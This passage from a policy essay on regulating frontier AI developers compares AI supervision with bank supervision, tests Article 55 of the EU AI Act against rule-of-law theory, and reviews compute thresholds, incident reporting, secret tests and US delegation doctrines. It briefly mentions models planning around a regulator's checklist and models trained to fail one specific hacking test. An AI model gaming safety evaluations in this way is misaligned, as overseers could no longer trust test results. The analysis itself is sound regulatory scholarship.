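Ball and Ramakrishnan estimate that five to ten American companies are building frontier systems. Supervising them all would take 50 to 120 examiners with teams of ARI's size, or 75 to 200 with teams as large as the Federal Reserve's. Even 50 is more than the AI Office's 38 safety staff. Hiring that many examiners is affordable, but finding enough people with the right skills would be difficult because developers can pay them far more. Wills hopes that public service and real decision-making power would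 attract some of them.

Examiners don't necessarily need to work at the company's offices. Some American bank supervisors work on the premises of the banks they oversee, while British ones generally don't. A team dedicated to one company may also see a small flaw there without knowing that other companies have it too. Some staff should therefore examine a single question across all developers, such as how they protect model weights. This would also help with capture, the tendency of officials to drift towards the interests of the firms they regulate, which Woods considers an unusually high risk when supervisors work so closely with firms.

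### What happened in banking

American bank supervision developed with little law behind it. Daniel Tarullo's *Is Bank Supervision Fit for Purpose?* draws on *Private Finance, Public Power*, a 2025 history in which Peter Conti-Brown and Sean Vanatta show that supervisors long relied on implied threats. Congress created a national supervisor, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), in the 1860s. Its examiners could tell a bank to stop a reckless practice even if the practice was legal. If the bank refused, the OCC could act only if the bank had also broken the statute, and its remedy was to close the bank. Closing a bank could deprive a whole area of credit, so the OCC sometimes let violations pass.

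Congress added milder remedies much later. In 1966 it let the agencies remove officials responsible for serious misconduct and order banks to stop "unsafe or unsound" practices, and in 1978 it added fines. Supervisors also gained informal leverage. A bank that wants quick approval for a merger may become much more willing to fix problems its supervisors have raised.

The FRONTIER Act could recreate the OCC's original problem. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* calls it a visibility bill with "a big stick attached", referring to its emergency authority. If the Secretary of Commerce had no powers between asking for information and stopping a model, minor problems would tend to go unanswered. Having no formal powers at all is worse. Woods recalls that in the 1920s the Governor of the Bank of England objected to Barclays and Lloyds buying risky businesses overseas. The Governor could not make them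 sell, so he denied the foreign subsidiaries access to the Bank's facilities, which had little immediate effect. Britain's AI Security Institute is in a similar position, since it can test only what developers agree to show it.

Tarullo, a former Federal Reserve governor, thinks bank supervision has few parallels in the rest of administrative law. Most of what supervisors tell a bank is not legally binding, yet the bank usually complies. Congress has also never said how safe it wants banks to be. They cannot be perfectly safe, because a bank that took no risks would make no loans. In the 1960s supervisors effectively decided how safe each bank should be. Since the 1980s, detailed rules on capital (shareholders' money that can absorb losses) have contained an answer, so it is unclear what supervisors should add. Tarullo suggests that they look for activities that technically comply with the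 rules but defeat their purpose.

Bank supervisors were supposed to use their discretion to catch dangers that the rules missed, but in 2023 they failed to do so. Silicon Valley Bank, Signature Bank and First Republic collapsed that spring, and all three were among the four largest bank failures in American history. With one possible exception, the banks appear to have complied with the capital and other rules for most of the period that official reviews examined. The reviews suggest that the supervisors' shortcomings lasted for years, under agency heads from both parties.

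Tarullo doubts that better leaders would be enough. Senior officials struggle to tell whether an examiner's judgment is good, so they issue procedures for examiners to follow. Examiners then have less reason to use their judgment, and banks can end up answering pointless requests while the real problem grows.

This casts doubt on Wills's third condition, that supervision could work, but doesn't refute it. Tarullo himself warns against reading too much into three case studies, and the public doesn't hear about failures that supervisors prevent by quietly persuading banks to fix problems. But American bank supervisors had well over a century of experience and volumes of rules to help them, and an AI supervisor would start with neither.

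American banking agencies have also narrowed supervision. In 2021 they adopted rules confirming that supervisory guidance is not legally binding. Since 2025, President Trump's appointees appear to have taken what Tarullo calls a "light touch approach", and he cites an October 2025 press report that the Federal Reserve would cut its supervision staff by 30%. Such a cut requires no change to the supervisors' statutory powers. A legislature that gives a supervisor wide discretion also lets a later government use very little of it. Requiring a minimum number of examinations each year would partly guard against this.

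### Which lessons apply to AI?

Like bank supervisors, AI regulators need intermediate remedies and a stated purpose. The stated purpose is more urgent for AI because there are no capital rules to supply one. An AI supervisor today would resemble the bank supervisor of the 1960s, deciding case by case how much risk society should accept. The RAISE Act's definition of catastrophic risk helps only a little, because it describes the outcomes that matter but sets no limit on how likely they can be for a release to be acceptable.

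Tarullo points out that the Environmental Protection Agency can measure the pollution coming out of a factory, but nobody can directly measure a bank's chance of failure. Regulators measure capital and cash reserves instead. Tests of AI models are also indirect measures of risk. Banks have long records of loans that went bad, which help regulators judge how much capital is enough, but nobody has a comparable record linking test scores to AI catastrophes. Capital also absorbs losses if the supervisor has misjudged the risk, whereas a good test score offers no such protection.

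Mistakes may also be harder to undo in AI than in banking. After Silicon Valley Bank failed on a Friday in March 2023, the Treasury, the Federal Reserve and the deposit insurer took emergency measures that weekend to stop the panic from spreading. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) identifies three limits to such comparisons: national supervisors' authority stops at borders, nobody can recall model weights once they are public, and a model may be able to read a checklist and plan around it. An AI supervisor therefore has to act earlier than a bank supervisor would, and on weaker evidence. This is a reason to give it discretion, but an equally good reason to worry about how it will use that discretion.

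### Limits that leave room for judgment

A legislature can confine discretion without replacing it with fixed rules, most simply by giving the supervisor a narrow purpose. If the statute covers only loss of control over a model and help with weapons of mass destruction or major cyberattacks, an official cannot use it to punish a developer because its chatbot offended a minister. Woods compares a supervisor to a doctor, who should not tell patients which car to buy. Wills wants a narrow purpose partly because successful regulators tend to collect extra tasks.

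Published criteria make the supervisor's remaining choices easier to predict. For a hacking test, the supervisor could announce that it will consider how often the model succeeded, how realistic the network was and whether safeguards would block the attack after release, without setting a pass mark. ARI claims that the Trump administration regularly prevents releases of frontier models on "unspecified criteria". If so, developers can't prepare for these decisions or argue with them effectively.

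Graduated responses help to stop officials from overreacting, and can also require them to act when they would otherwise do nothing. After the savings and loan crisis of the late 1980s, Congress required bank regulators to sort banks into categories by capital. As a bank falls into lower categories, the regulator must take some measures and may choose others. An AI law could work the same way. For example, if a model succeeded in three of ten attempts at a hacking test, the law might require the supervisor to open an examination within two days, but let it choose between further tests, blocking the model's hacking abilities and delaying its release.

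Written reasons and an internal appeal work best together. The examiner would record the evidence and explain why a milder step wouldn't be enough, and a senior official from outside the team would check the decision within a few days. Most of this record would have to stay confidential, but a judge or a legislative committee could still review it. Woods thinks supervisors' conclusions need robust challenge inside the regulator, along with clear rules and review by the courts. An internal appeal won't help a developer that is afraid to annoy examiners it meets every week, so the regulator should review some decisions even when nobody appeals.

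A time limit, such as seven days for an emergency order, makes the order lapse unless someone justifies renewing it. But it also gives officials a reason to avoid issuing an order at all. An examiner could instead mention informally that the regulator would prefer a later launch, and a developer would probably comply to protect its licence. The regulator would not have to give reasons for such a request or set an end date, and the developer could not appeal it.

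Most supervision in banking works through informal requests, so limits that apply only to formal orders would leave much of a supervisor's power unchecked. Banning informal requests would be a mistake, since a phone call is often the quickest way to fix a small problem. A better rule would require supervisors to log every request to delay or change a model, and let the developer insist on a formal order at any point.

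## Can technical safety duties satisfy the rule of law?

A developer that insists on a formal order can properly contest it only if the law specified the developer's duties in advance. This is hard in frontier AI because nobody can yet define safe conduct as precisely as a speed limit does. A legislature can write a broad duty to keep risk down and leave officials to work out what it means, or it can write a narrow technical rule that may soon measure the wrong thing. Both kinds of duty strain the rule of law, the ideal that officials exercise power under public, clear, stable and general rules that also bind the officials themselves.

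### What Fuller, Raz and Waldron expected of law

In *The Morality of Law* (1964), the American legal philosopher Lon Fuller described a fictional king, Rex, who fails to make law in eight ways, and drew a requirement from each failure. Laws should be general, public, prospective (in place before the conduct they govern), clear, consistent with one another, possible to obey and reasonably stable, and officials should enforce them as announced.

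Fuller thought these requirements treat people as capable of understanding rules and running their own lives. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Rule of Law* (2016) quotes his argument that judging someone by a secret law, or ordering them to do the impossible, shows indifference to their "powers of self-determination". But he didn't think general rules suited every task of government, and he accepted that a complex administration sometimes needs "managerial direction". An examiner who asks a developer for 90 more attempts at a hacking test is arguably giving that kind of direction.

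Joseph Raz started from the idea that law must be able to guide what people do. *The Rule of Law and its Limits* divides Raz's version of the ideal into two requirements, that governments rule by law and that people can follow those laws. According to *A Conversation on the Rule of Law* (2025), Raz held that a law must be capable of guiding behaviour "however inefficiently", so a poorly drafted duty is still law. He also compared the rule of law to the sharpness of a knife, which makes the knife better at cutting whether the purpose is good or bad. A safety statute could therefore be clear enough to follow and still fail to protect anyone.

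In *The Rule of Law and the Importance of Procedure*, Jeremy Waldron argues that lists like Fuller's leave out what most people want when they demand the rule of law. For example, protesters in Pakistan wanted independent judges, and lawyers for the detainees at Guantanamo Bay wanted hearings. Waldron adds ten procedural requirements, including an impartial tribunal and reasons that respond to each side's arguments.

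Waldron also thinks of law as something people can argue about. If the regulator tells a developer that its safeguards are inadequate, the developer should be able to argue about what "adequate" means, given the rest of the statute. Waldron admits that a rule open to argument is harder to predict. But he defends standards such as "reasonable" because lawmakers who use them trust people to think about their conduct instead of mechanically matching it to a rule.

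Law & Liberty's *Thinking About the Rule of Law* takes the opposite view, arguing that law should keep closely to rules and leave loose standards to politics, since anyone who applies a vague standard has to fall back on policy preferences. That is a fair warning about an official with a grudge against one developer. But the argument, taken strictly, would also rule out the ordinary duty to take reasonable care, which courts have long applied.

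Arguments from dignity are weaker here than in most of the cases these philosophers discuss, because a frontier AI developer is a rich company with a legal department. It has a stronger claim to predictability, because its staff, investors and customers make plans that depend on whether it can release a model. Vague duties also make it easier for officials to treat one company worse than its rival.

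### Two duties and eight tests

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at Union level". A systemic risk is roughly one that comes from these models' special capabilities and significantly affects the EU market, either through their reach or through foreseeable harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The article also requires providers to evaluate their models, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity.

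A hypothetical "network rule" can serve as a comparison. Before releasing a model, a developer must give it 100 attempts at taking over a particular simulated company network, using the regulator's instructions. If more than 20 attempts succeed, the developer may not release the model.

| Fuller's requirement | Article 55 duty to assess and mitigate | Network rule |
|---|---|---|
| Generality | Met: it covers every provider of a model with systemic risk | Met: it covers every developer |
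| Publicity | Met: the Act is public | Met only if the regulator publishes the network, which lets developers train on it |
| Prospectivity | Mostly met: providers had a year's notice, and have until August 2027 for older models | Met if it applies only to later releases |
| Clarity | Largely unmet: no required method and no acceptable level of risk | Met: anyone can count to 20 |
| Consistency | Uncertain: a safeguard against one risk may worsen another | Met |
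| Possibility of compliance | Depends on how much mitigation is enough | Met: a developer can keep the model back |
| Constancy | Met on paper, though the practical meaning will shift | Unmet: the regulator must keep replacing the network |
| Agreement between rule and enforcement | Hard to judge, because the words fit many decisions | Easy to check |

Article 55's main problem is a lack of clarity. Suppose the model that took over a simulated network in three of ten attempts gets a new filter, and then succeeds in only one of ten. Its developer has assessed a risk and mitigated it. Whether the developer has done enough depends on how likely an attack must be before the risk is unacceptable, and on how much weight to give to undefended networks. Article 55 settles neither point. It does give some guidance, as Raz would require, because a developer that ran no tests would obviously be in breach.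 But most real releases will fall between no effort and perfect safety.

The network rule is clear but won't stay useful for long. Companies will improve their defences and attackers will find new methods, so a network that looks realistic today may be outdated in two years. If the regulator replaces the network often, a developer may begin a long training run under one test and finish under another. Leaving it unchanged would keep the rule constant but make it increasingly pointless.

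The network rule does worst at achieving its purpose, which Fuller's list does not require of a rule. It would let through a model that was very bad at hacking but could help someone make a biological weapon. A developer could also train its model to fail on that one network while leaving its other hacking abilities intact. Running 100 attempts instead of ten reduces the role of luck, but a model with a true success rate of 25% would still pass about 15% of the time.

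### Principles, rules and who should write them

Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *From Principles to Rules*, offer a method for deciding how specific a safety duty should be. They put principles and rules at opposite ends of a spectrum. A principle such as "drive at a reasonable speed" leaves the driver to work out what it requires, while a rule such as a speed limit of 70 miles per hour specifies this in advance. They recommend choosing a point on the spectrum for each duty separately, because one statute can sensibly contain both principles and rules.

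They set the upper limit on detail by asking how well anyone understands the risk, whether specific conduct is known to reduce it, how much legal certainty matters, and how far companies' incentives match the public's. They then ask whether the legislature, the regulator or a standards body should supply the detail. That depends on each body's expertise, information and incentives, how often the requirement will need updating, and whether the body that delegates the work can oversee the one doing it.

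Schuett and colleagues apply these questions to nine safety practices that the British government listed in 2023. They conclude that reporting duties can already be quite specific, since governments roughly know what information they want and developers have commercial reasons to withhold it. Duties to evaluate models should stay abstract for now, because evaluators have no settled best practice and the best way to draw out a model's hidden abilities can vary between models. The developer's own staff usually know most about how to do this. By this reasoning, New York's 72-hour reporting deadline is appropriately specific, and the network rule is premature.

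Schuett and colleagues recommend starting mostly with principles, watching closely how developers apply them and quickly building up the regulator's expertise. More rules could follow as good practice emerges. American nuclear regulators moved in the opposite direction. They began with specific requirements and shifted towards principles from the 1990s, after those requirements had failed to prevent the accident at Three Mile Island and had come to seem overly burdensome. But Schuett and colleagues point out that nuclear regulators, unlike AI regulators, at first knew more than the industry, because the military had developed the technology.

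The chapter states seven assumptions behind the recommendation, and two of them seem doubtful on rule-of-law grounds. One is that regulators are better at judging a company's safety practices than at writing detailed rules. This is probably right, since finding a flaw in a safety argument is easier than writing a good one. But judging every developer's practices case by case takes many skilled people, and the AI Office's safety team is small.

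The other argument is that frontier AI developers can handle legal uncertainty because they are few and rich. Money helps a company hire lawyers who can guess what the regulator wants, but it doesn't protect the company if the regulator accepts a rival's weaker safeguards under the same wording. Schuett and colleagues list bias and arbitrariness among the weaknesses of principles, but their answer to uncertainty addresses its expense and leaves unequal treatment to be solved by other means.

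They also acknowledge that developers' poor incentives don't settle the choice between principles and rules. A company that wants to spend less on safety may interpret a principle too loosely, but it may just as easily look for loopholes in a rule.

### How the Code of Practice fills in Article 55

The EU has tried to get some of the benefits of both. In July 2025 a group of independent experts finished the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, whose safety and security chapter describes how companies can meet Article 55 in practice. A company that signs the code promises to write a framework for managing systemic risk and to examine at least four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. It must define measurable levels of risk in advance, decide which are acceptable, and leave a safety margin. If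 it finds a model's risk unacceptable, it must fix the problem before going ahead with the release. It also sends the AI Office a report on the model.

This would help quite a lot with the hypothetical model. Its developer might have written a year earlier that extra safeguards were necessary for any model that could take over an undefended network in a fifth of its attempts. After the model succeeded in three attempts out of ten, an official could point to that sentence and ask for more attempts, and then for the safeguards. The official and the developer would be arguing about a definite commitment rather than the whole meaning of "mitigate".

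But the developer chose the figure of one fifth. A less cautious competitor could have chosen one half, and the two companies would then follow different rules in practice despite having identical legal duties. The Commission can object that a company has set its limit too high, but it has to rely on the broad wording of Article 55 to do so. So the Code defines the steps of risk management much more clearly than the amount of risk that society will accept.

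Following the Code has a modest legal effect. The AI Act lets providers rely on an approved code to demonstrate compliance until European standards bodies produce a harmonised standard, a technical standard written at the Commission's request. Following a harmonised standard creates a "presumption of conformity", which means the law assumes that the company has met the duties the standard covers unless someone shows otherwise. The Code creates no such presumption, but the Commission must take commitments made under it into account when it sets a fine.

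A company may refuse to sign the Code, but it must then show the Commission another adequate way of meeting its duties. Meta refused in July 2025. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, complained that the Code introduced legal uncertainties and went well beyond the Act. xAI signed the safety and security chapter but not the rest. Refusing is a somewhat odd response to legal uncertainty, since it leaves Meta with only the text of Article 55, which the Code was intended to explain. But Meta had a point about pressure. The Code is less voluntary because the same body that invited companies to sign it can also fine them.

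### Clear definitions of the wrong thing

A law on frontier models needs to define "frontier model", and most legislatures have used the amount of computing that went into training. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* explains that this measure appeals to lawyers because a developer can estimate it before training begins, and so know early whether the law will apply, and a regulator can check it afterwards. A computing threshold does very well on Fuller's tests of clarity and prospectivity.

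Computing power serves as a proxy for capability, and capability as a proxy for risk, but both proxies can fail. OpenAI's o1-mini suggested how computing power can be a poor measure of capability. Capability can also be a poor measure of risk, because a very capable model may still be fairly low-risk if nobody can use it to cause serious harm.

American export controls had a similar problem. In the 1990s they defined a supercomputer by how many million theoretical operations it could perform each second. As hardware improved, the limit soon covered ordinary commercial machines, and the Clinton administration had to raise it repeatedly to avoid hurting American manufacturers. Eventually the measure itself became obsolete, and *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* judges that the controls were ineffective at best for several years. An AI threshold could instead become too narrow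 as algorithms improve, which is more worrying because nobody lobbies to include a dangerous model that the law has missed.

Legislators have tried several fixes. The May 2024 version of California's SB 1047 covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and also any model that could reasonably match the performance of a 2024 model trained at that level. The performance test would have covered newer models that needed less computing to reach the same performance. But commonly used benchmarks keep changing, so it was unclear what matching a 2024 model on them would mean. The final bill dropped the performance test and added a requirement that training cost more than $100 million. This narrowed the definition, and would have narrowed it further as computing got cheaper.

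The AI Act combines a compute threshold with case-by-case judgement. It presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations has the high-impact capabilities that trigger the extra duties, and it lets the Commission designate other models based on criteria such as benchmark results and the number of users. Most developers can tell from the threshold whether to expect the extra duties, and the Commission can still designate a model below it that turns out to be dangerous. The Commission may also change the threshold, though how quickly a regulator can do so is a separate problem.

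*Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* raises the more radical idea of defining a frontier model by what the regulator doesn't yet understand. There is a precedent in American chemicals law, under which the Environmental Protection Agency keeps a list of substances manufactured in the country, and any substance not on the list counts as new and needs permission. Similarly, an AI model would leave the frontier category once officials knew enough about it. This definition fits the reason for regulating frontier models better than any count of operations, but developers would struggle to predict when officials would decide they knew enough.

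How precise a definition needs to be depends on its legal consequences. If crossing a threshold only means that a developer has to file a report, a rough proxy is good enough, because wrongly including a harmless model leads only to an unnecessary report. If the threshold alone determined whether a company could release a model, it would need to track danger far more closely than training computation does.

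### Which incidents must a developer report?

It can also be unclear when a duty begins. Article 55 requires providers to report "serious incidents" without undue delay. The Act defines these as incidents or malfunctions of an AI system that directly or indirectly lead to death or serious harm to someone's health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of legal obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

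The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 is open to dispute under nearly all of these headings. Nobody died. The developer's lawyer could say that a platform for sharing AI models, though important to the industry, isn't critical infrastructure and that its owners could reverse the disruption. An official might reply that the cost of investigating and rebuilding the affected systems was serious harm to property. They could also argue about the word "system", because Article 55 binds providers of models, and it isn't obvious how the definition applies when a developer runs a model only internally.

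In this case the developer knows how to write a report but doesn't know whether it has to. This uncertainty is especially a problem in a reporting law, because if a developer decides that an incident doesn't count, the regulator may never hear of it and so can't correct the developer's reading of the law.

The Code of Practice clears up some of this. It treats a serious cybersecurity breach as a separate category, expressly including cyberattacks and the theft of model weights. Signatories have five days to send a first report of such a breach, compared with two days for a disruption of critical infrastructure, ten for a death and 15 for the remaining harms. A signatory whose model broke into another company's systems would struggle to justify not reporting it. A company that hadn't signed could still argue that a voluntary code can't add a new harm to the list in the Act.

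New York made the opposite choice. The RAISE Act's injury requirement for stolen weights is fairly clear, but it excludes most thefts that a regulator would want to know about. It would be better to accept a broad trigger and make reporting easy. The regulator could ask for a one-page notice whenever a model gained unauthorized access to someone else's system. It could also publish anonymous examples of incidents it considers serious, and promise not to fine companies that relied on a reasonable reading of the definition before those examples appeared.

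### Secret tests and public law

Regulators have good reasons to keep parts of a safety test secret. If the questions are public, a developer can train a model on them, perhaps unintentionally, since published questions tend to end up in training data. Some tests also contain information about weapons that nobody should publish. And a company that knows the details of a test can design a product that behaves well only during the test. Schuett and colleagues mention the Volkswagen scandal, in which software in the company's diesel cars recognised emissions tests and cut pollution while they lasted.

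Fuller's requirement that laws be public weighs on the other side, and EU judges have taken it seriously even where security was at stake. In 2005 security staff in Vienna ordered Gottfried Heinrich off a plane because he had tennis rackets in his hand luggage. The list of forbidden articles was in an annex to an EU regulation, and the Commission had never published the annex. In 2009 the EU's Court of Justice held that the annex could not bind passengers.

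The Court extended the argument to technical standards in its Public.Resource.Org judgment of March 2024. Two non-profit organisations had asked the Commission for copies of four harmonised standards, three of them on toy safety. The Commission refused, to protect the commercial interests of the standards bodies, which sell copies. A lower court agreed, but the Court of Justice did not. It reasoned that harmonised standards are part of EU law because of their legal effects, so people need free access to them to find out what the law requires. The Court did not decide whether copyright protects such standards.

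When standards bodies finish a harmonised standard for frontier models, people should be able to read it on the same basis, though not necessarily every test question. Public.Resource.Org concerned the exception for commercial interests, which a strong enough public interest can outweigh under the EU's rules on access to documents. The exception for public security doesn't allow for that balancing. The Commission could therefore have to release a standard that requires testing whether a model helps with biological weapons, but still withhold the test questions about viruses.

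School exams are a reasonable model for safety tests. Pupils know the syllabus, the length of the exam and how examiners mark it, and they can practise on old papers, but they don't see the questions in advance. An AI regulator could likewise publish the ability it is testing, the number of attempts, the tools the model may use, the scoring method and the pass mark, along with a few sample tasks.

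The pass mark has to be public. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that laws tell citizens what to do and also tell officials how to respond if they don't. A secret law can still guide officials. If the pass mark were secret, officials would know when to block a release, but developers wouldn't know what score their models needed. Keeping the test questions secret does less harm, provided that someone outside the regulator can check them. A mistake in the scoring software could fail a safe model, and its developer would need some way to discover this before missing its launch date.

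### Could a US court strike down a vague AI law?

American courts can strike down a law for being too vague, because the Constitution forbids the government to take liberty or property without due process. A law fails if it doesn't give ordinary people fair notice of what it forbids, or if it is so open-ended that it invites arbitrary enforcement. The second ground is close to the concern raised in Law & Liberty about officials' preferences.

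The vagueness doctrine usually protects businesses less than it protects individuals. In *Hoffman Estates* (1982), a case about a town's rules for shops selling drug paraphernalia, the Supreme Court said it tolerates more vagueness in economic regulation because companies can study the law in advance and ask officials what it means. The Court also tolerates more vagueness in laws with civil penalties than in criminal laws, and less in laws that threaten free speech.

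In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), a more interesting precedent for safety law, the Supreme Court struck down part of a federal statute that lengthened prison sentences for people whose earlier crimes involved "a serious potential risk of physical injury to another". Judges had to imagine the ordinary version of each crime, estimate how risky it was, and decide how much risk was too much, and the statute gave them little guidance on any of these steps. The Court added that it saw no general problem with laws that apply a standard such as "substantial risk" to what someone actually did.

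A duty to reduce catastrophic risk has some of the same weaknesses. An official must imagine how strangers might misuse a model, estimate the chance of disaster and choose an acceptable level. But the official would be assessing an actual model, with its test results and safeguards, which brings the duty much closer to the laws the Court said it would accept. Published guidance would further strengthen the regulator's position. A developer challenging such a law would probably have a better chance arguing that it lacked fair notice in its own case than arguing that the whole statute was void.

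Companies have already challenged state AI laws on other subjects as vague. In April 2025 X Corp. challenged a Minnesota law against election deepfakes partly for vagueness. In December 2025 xAI sued California over a statute that requires developers to publish a "high-level summary" of their training data, arguing that the statute was vague and violated the company's free speech and property rights. Both companies could ask for the stricter review that applies to speech. Rules about network tests or the security of model weights would give them weaker grounds to ask for it.

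California's and New York's frontier laws have another defence because they require large developers to write safety frameworks and then follow them. A company would struggle to convince a judge that it didn't understand its own framework. But a cautious legal department will fill the framework with phrases like "where appropriate", leaving the regulator little to enforce.

### A duty that nobody knows how to meet

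Suppose a statute allowed a developer to release a model only after showing that the model had less than a one-in-a-million chance per year of contributing to a catastrophe. No accepted method exists for showing this. Would this duty be unlawful, unfair, or just very demanding?

Fuller compared lawmakers to teachers, who sometimes ask pupils for more than they can do, hoping to stretch them. When a pupil falls short, the teacher can praise the progress. But an official enforcing an impossible law must either punish someone who couldn't have complied or ignore the violation, which shows everyone that the law isn't serious.

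A developer can comply with the one-in-a-million duty by not releasing the model, so the duty isn't impossible in quite that sense. An order to make a model safe after thousands of people had downloaded its weights might well be impossible, since the developer can't change their copies. A legislature can fairly make release conditional on something difficult, but it shouldn't punish a company for failing to make changes that are no longer possible.

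Developers would rightly object that a condition nobody can meet is a ban, at least until someone invents a way to meet it. A ban can be lawful, and there may be good reasons for one, but legislators should vote for it openly instead of hiding it in a technical standard.

American law has sometimes set targets beyond the technology of the day. In 1970 Congress told carmakers to cut certain exhaust emissions by 90% by the 1975 model year, although they had no proven way to do it. The companies protested, the regulator refused them extra time, a federal court ordered it to reconsider, and the deadline slipped. But the duty still forced companies to develop new technology. Most American cars of the 1975 model year had catalytic converters, and the industry reached the main targets some years late.

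That worked partly because anyone could put a probe in an exhaust pipe and see how close a car was to the target. A developer trying to get below one in a million has no such instrument, so it couldn't tell whether another year of safety research had brought it closer. A legislature that wants to push developers would do better to demand observable results, such as withstanding a month of attacks by independent testers. It could raise the standard as testers improve.

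The answer also differs for delay and punishment. If a developer can't show that a model is acceptably safe, a regulator with the power to delay its release may reasonably do so, even if the company did everything experts currently know how to do. Fining that company would be unfair, because it wouldn't know what to do differently next time. Fines make sense for a developer that skipped the known tests, ignored its own framework or hid the three successes.

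## What can a legislature leave to the regulator, and how fast can rules change?

The tests that experts know how to run, and the models that need them, change from year to year. A legislature can't rewrite a statute that often, so it usually delegates some of the detail, which means giving a regulator the power to make rules or decisions. Courts in the United States and the European Union limit how much a legislature can delegate. Even a regulator with broad powers may need more than a year to change a single number in a rule.

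### What Congress can hand over

The US Constitution gives legislative power to Congress, and under the nondelegation doctrine Congress may not give it away. In practice, courts let Congress delegate broadly if it supplies an "intelligible principle" to guide the agency, and they have accepted one as loose as an instruction to be "generally fair and equitable". According to *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, the Supreme Court has used the doctrine to strike down statutes only twice, both times in 1935.

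Some Supreme Court justices want a stricter test. In a 2019 dissent, Neil Gorsuch argued that Congress must make the policy decisions itself and leave agencies only the details. But in June 2025, six of the nine justices kept the old test in *FCC v. Consumers' Research*. The case concerned a fund that subsidises phone and internet services for schools, libraries, rural hospitals and people who are poor or live in remote areas. Telecommunications companies pay for it, and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) sets their share every quarter. The advocacy group Consumers' Research objected that Congress had put no numerical limit on what the FCC could collect.

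Justice Elena Kagan's majority opinion (available on FindLaw) explained that Congress must make clear both the general policy and the boundaries of the agency's power. The statute required "sufficient" contributions, which she read to mean that the FCC must collect enough to fund its programmes but no more. Her discussion of definitions is more useful for AI. The statute describes the subsidised services as "an evolving level" that the FCC re-establishes as technology advances. The Court accepted this because the FCC must keep applying the same criteria, funding only services that are essential, affordable and widely used. Similarly, an agency could keep changing how it identifies dangerous AI models, provided that Congress had defined which dangers it should look for.

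A court could still strike down a broad grant of power after the ruling. Notice & Comment, the blog of the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, notes that the main opinions all stressed proportionality, meaning that the more power an agency has, the less discretion Congress may give it. Congress could therefore leave an agency fairly free to decide which developers must file a report, but it should give more guidance on which ones need a licence.

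Under the **major questions doctrine**, an agency that claims power over a matter of great economic or political significance must point to clear authorization from Congress. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court rejected a plan to cut carbon emissions partly by moving electricity generation from coal to gas, wind and solar. The Clean Air Act let the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) base its standards on the "best system of emission reduction", but the Court didn't think those words clearly allowed the agency to restructure the energy market.

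The major questions doctrine came up again in the Supreme Court's *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026). Six justices held that a 1977 statute on economic emergencies did not let the president impose tariffs. Only three, John Roberts, Gorsuch and Amy Coney Barrett, relied on the doctrine, and they said it has no exception for emergencies or foreign affairs. Kagan, Sonia Sotomayor and Ketanji Brown Jackson thought an ordinary reading of the statute was enough. The statement about exceptions therefore does not bind later courts, but a regulator would be unwise to count on a court rejecting it.

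All six agreed that a power to "regulate" imports does not include a power to tax them. If Congress wants developers to pay a federal regulator's running costs, as New York's do, it should expressly authorize the charge.

Roberts also counted it against the government that no president had used the 1977 statute for tariffs in half a century. That reasoning would make it harder to regulate frontier AI under an old law. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI relied on the Defense Production Act to require reports from developers. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, think the Act might support some reporting, but not restrictions on releasing a model, because its purpose is to secure supplies for national defence. They conclude that no existing agency can restrict frontier AI in general, and that Congress would have to grant the power.

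Mark and Scher have "no doubt" that requiring approval for AI models would raise a major question. That seems right for a licence. It is much less obvious for reporting, since according to *Radical Optionality*, the Biden administration's proposed rule would have required about five companies to send an email every few months.

***Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*** (2024) requires courts to decide for themselves what an ambiguous statute means. For the previous forty years, they had accepted an agency's reading if it was reasonable. In 2010, for example, the Department of Energy decided that "small electric motors" included motors of up to three horsepower. Manufacturers sued, arguing that motors above one horsepower were too powerful to count as small. The court found the statute ambiguous and accepted the department's definition. After *Loper Bright*, a judge would decide which side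 had the better reading and give weight to the department's view only as far as it was persuasive.

Kagan, who dissented, warned that judges would now settle questions such as "[w]hat rules are going to constrain the development of A.I.?" *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* argues that she probably overstated the danger, because Congress can still expressly authorise an agency to define a term. Van Arsdale and Frazier (2023), in *Defining “Frontier AI”*, cite the federal pesticide statute, under which a "pest" includes any organism that the EPA's administrator declares to be one. Under such a clause, the judge checks that the agency stayed within its power and gave good reasons, but does not choose the definition.

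Caputo interprets these rulings as an attempt to move decisions to institutions the public can identify and understand. He agrees with the Court that agencies have become too hard to follow, but thinks its remedy makes them less capable just as AI requires more of them.

All three doctrines apply to federal agencies, and states have their own. In *Boreali v. Axelrod* (1987), New York's highest court struck down a health council's restrictions on indoor smoking because the council had made policy choices that belonged to the legislature. The RAISE Act's computing threshold is part of a statutory definition, which a regulation generally can't override, so New York's DIGIT would probably have to ask the legislature to change it.

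### Three versions of one clause

Suppose Congress passes a law that requires developers of "covered models" to report dangerous test results and lets an agency delay a release for up to 30 days. A company then trains a model with 2 × 10^24 operations, one-fiftieth of New York's threshold. The model is mediocre at most things but very good at breaking into company networks. Whether the agency can cover it depends on how Congress defined "covered model."

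The first draft is silent about who decides:

> "Covered model" means an AI model with capabilities at or near the most advanced then available. The Agency may issue rules to carry out this Act.

The agency issues a rule that covers any model able to take over a test network in a fifth of its attempts. The developer replies that "capabilities" in the statute means general ability, which its model lacks. Under *Loper Bright*, a judge would decide which reading is correct, and the developer would have a decent chance of winning. The agency could argue that its power to issue rules implies a power to define the term, but courts are now less willing to accept such arguments. Nondelegation would barely be an issue, because Congress has delegated so little.

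The second draft is broad:

> "Covered model" means any AI model that the Agency designates by rule in the public interest.

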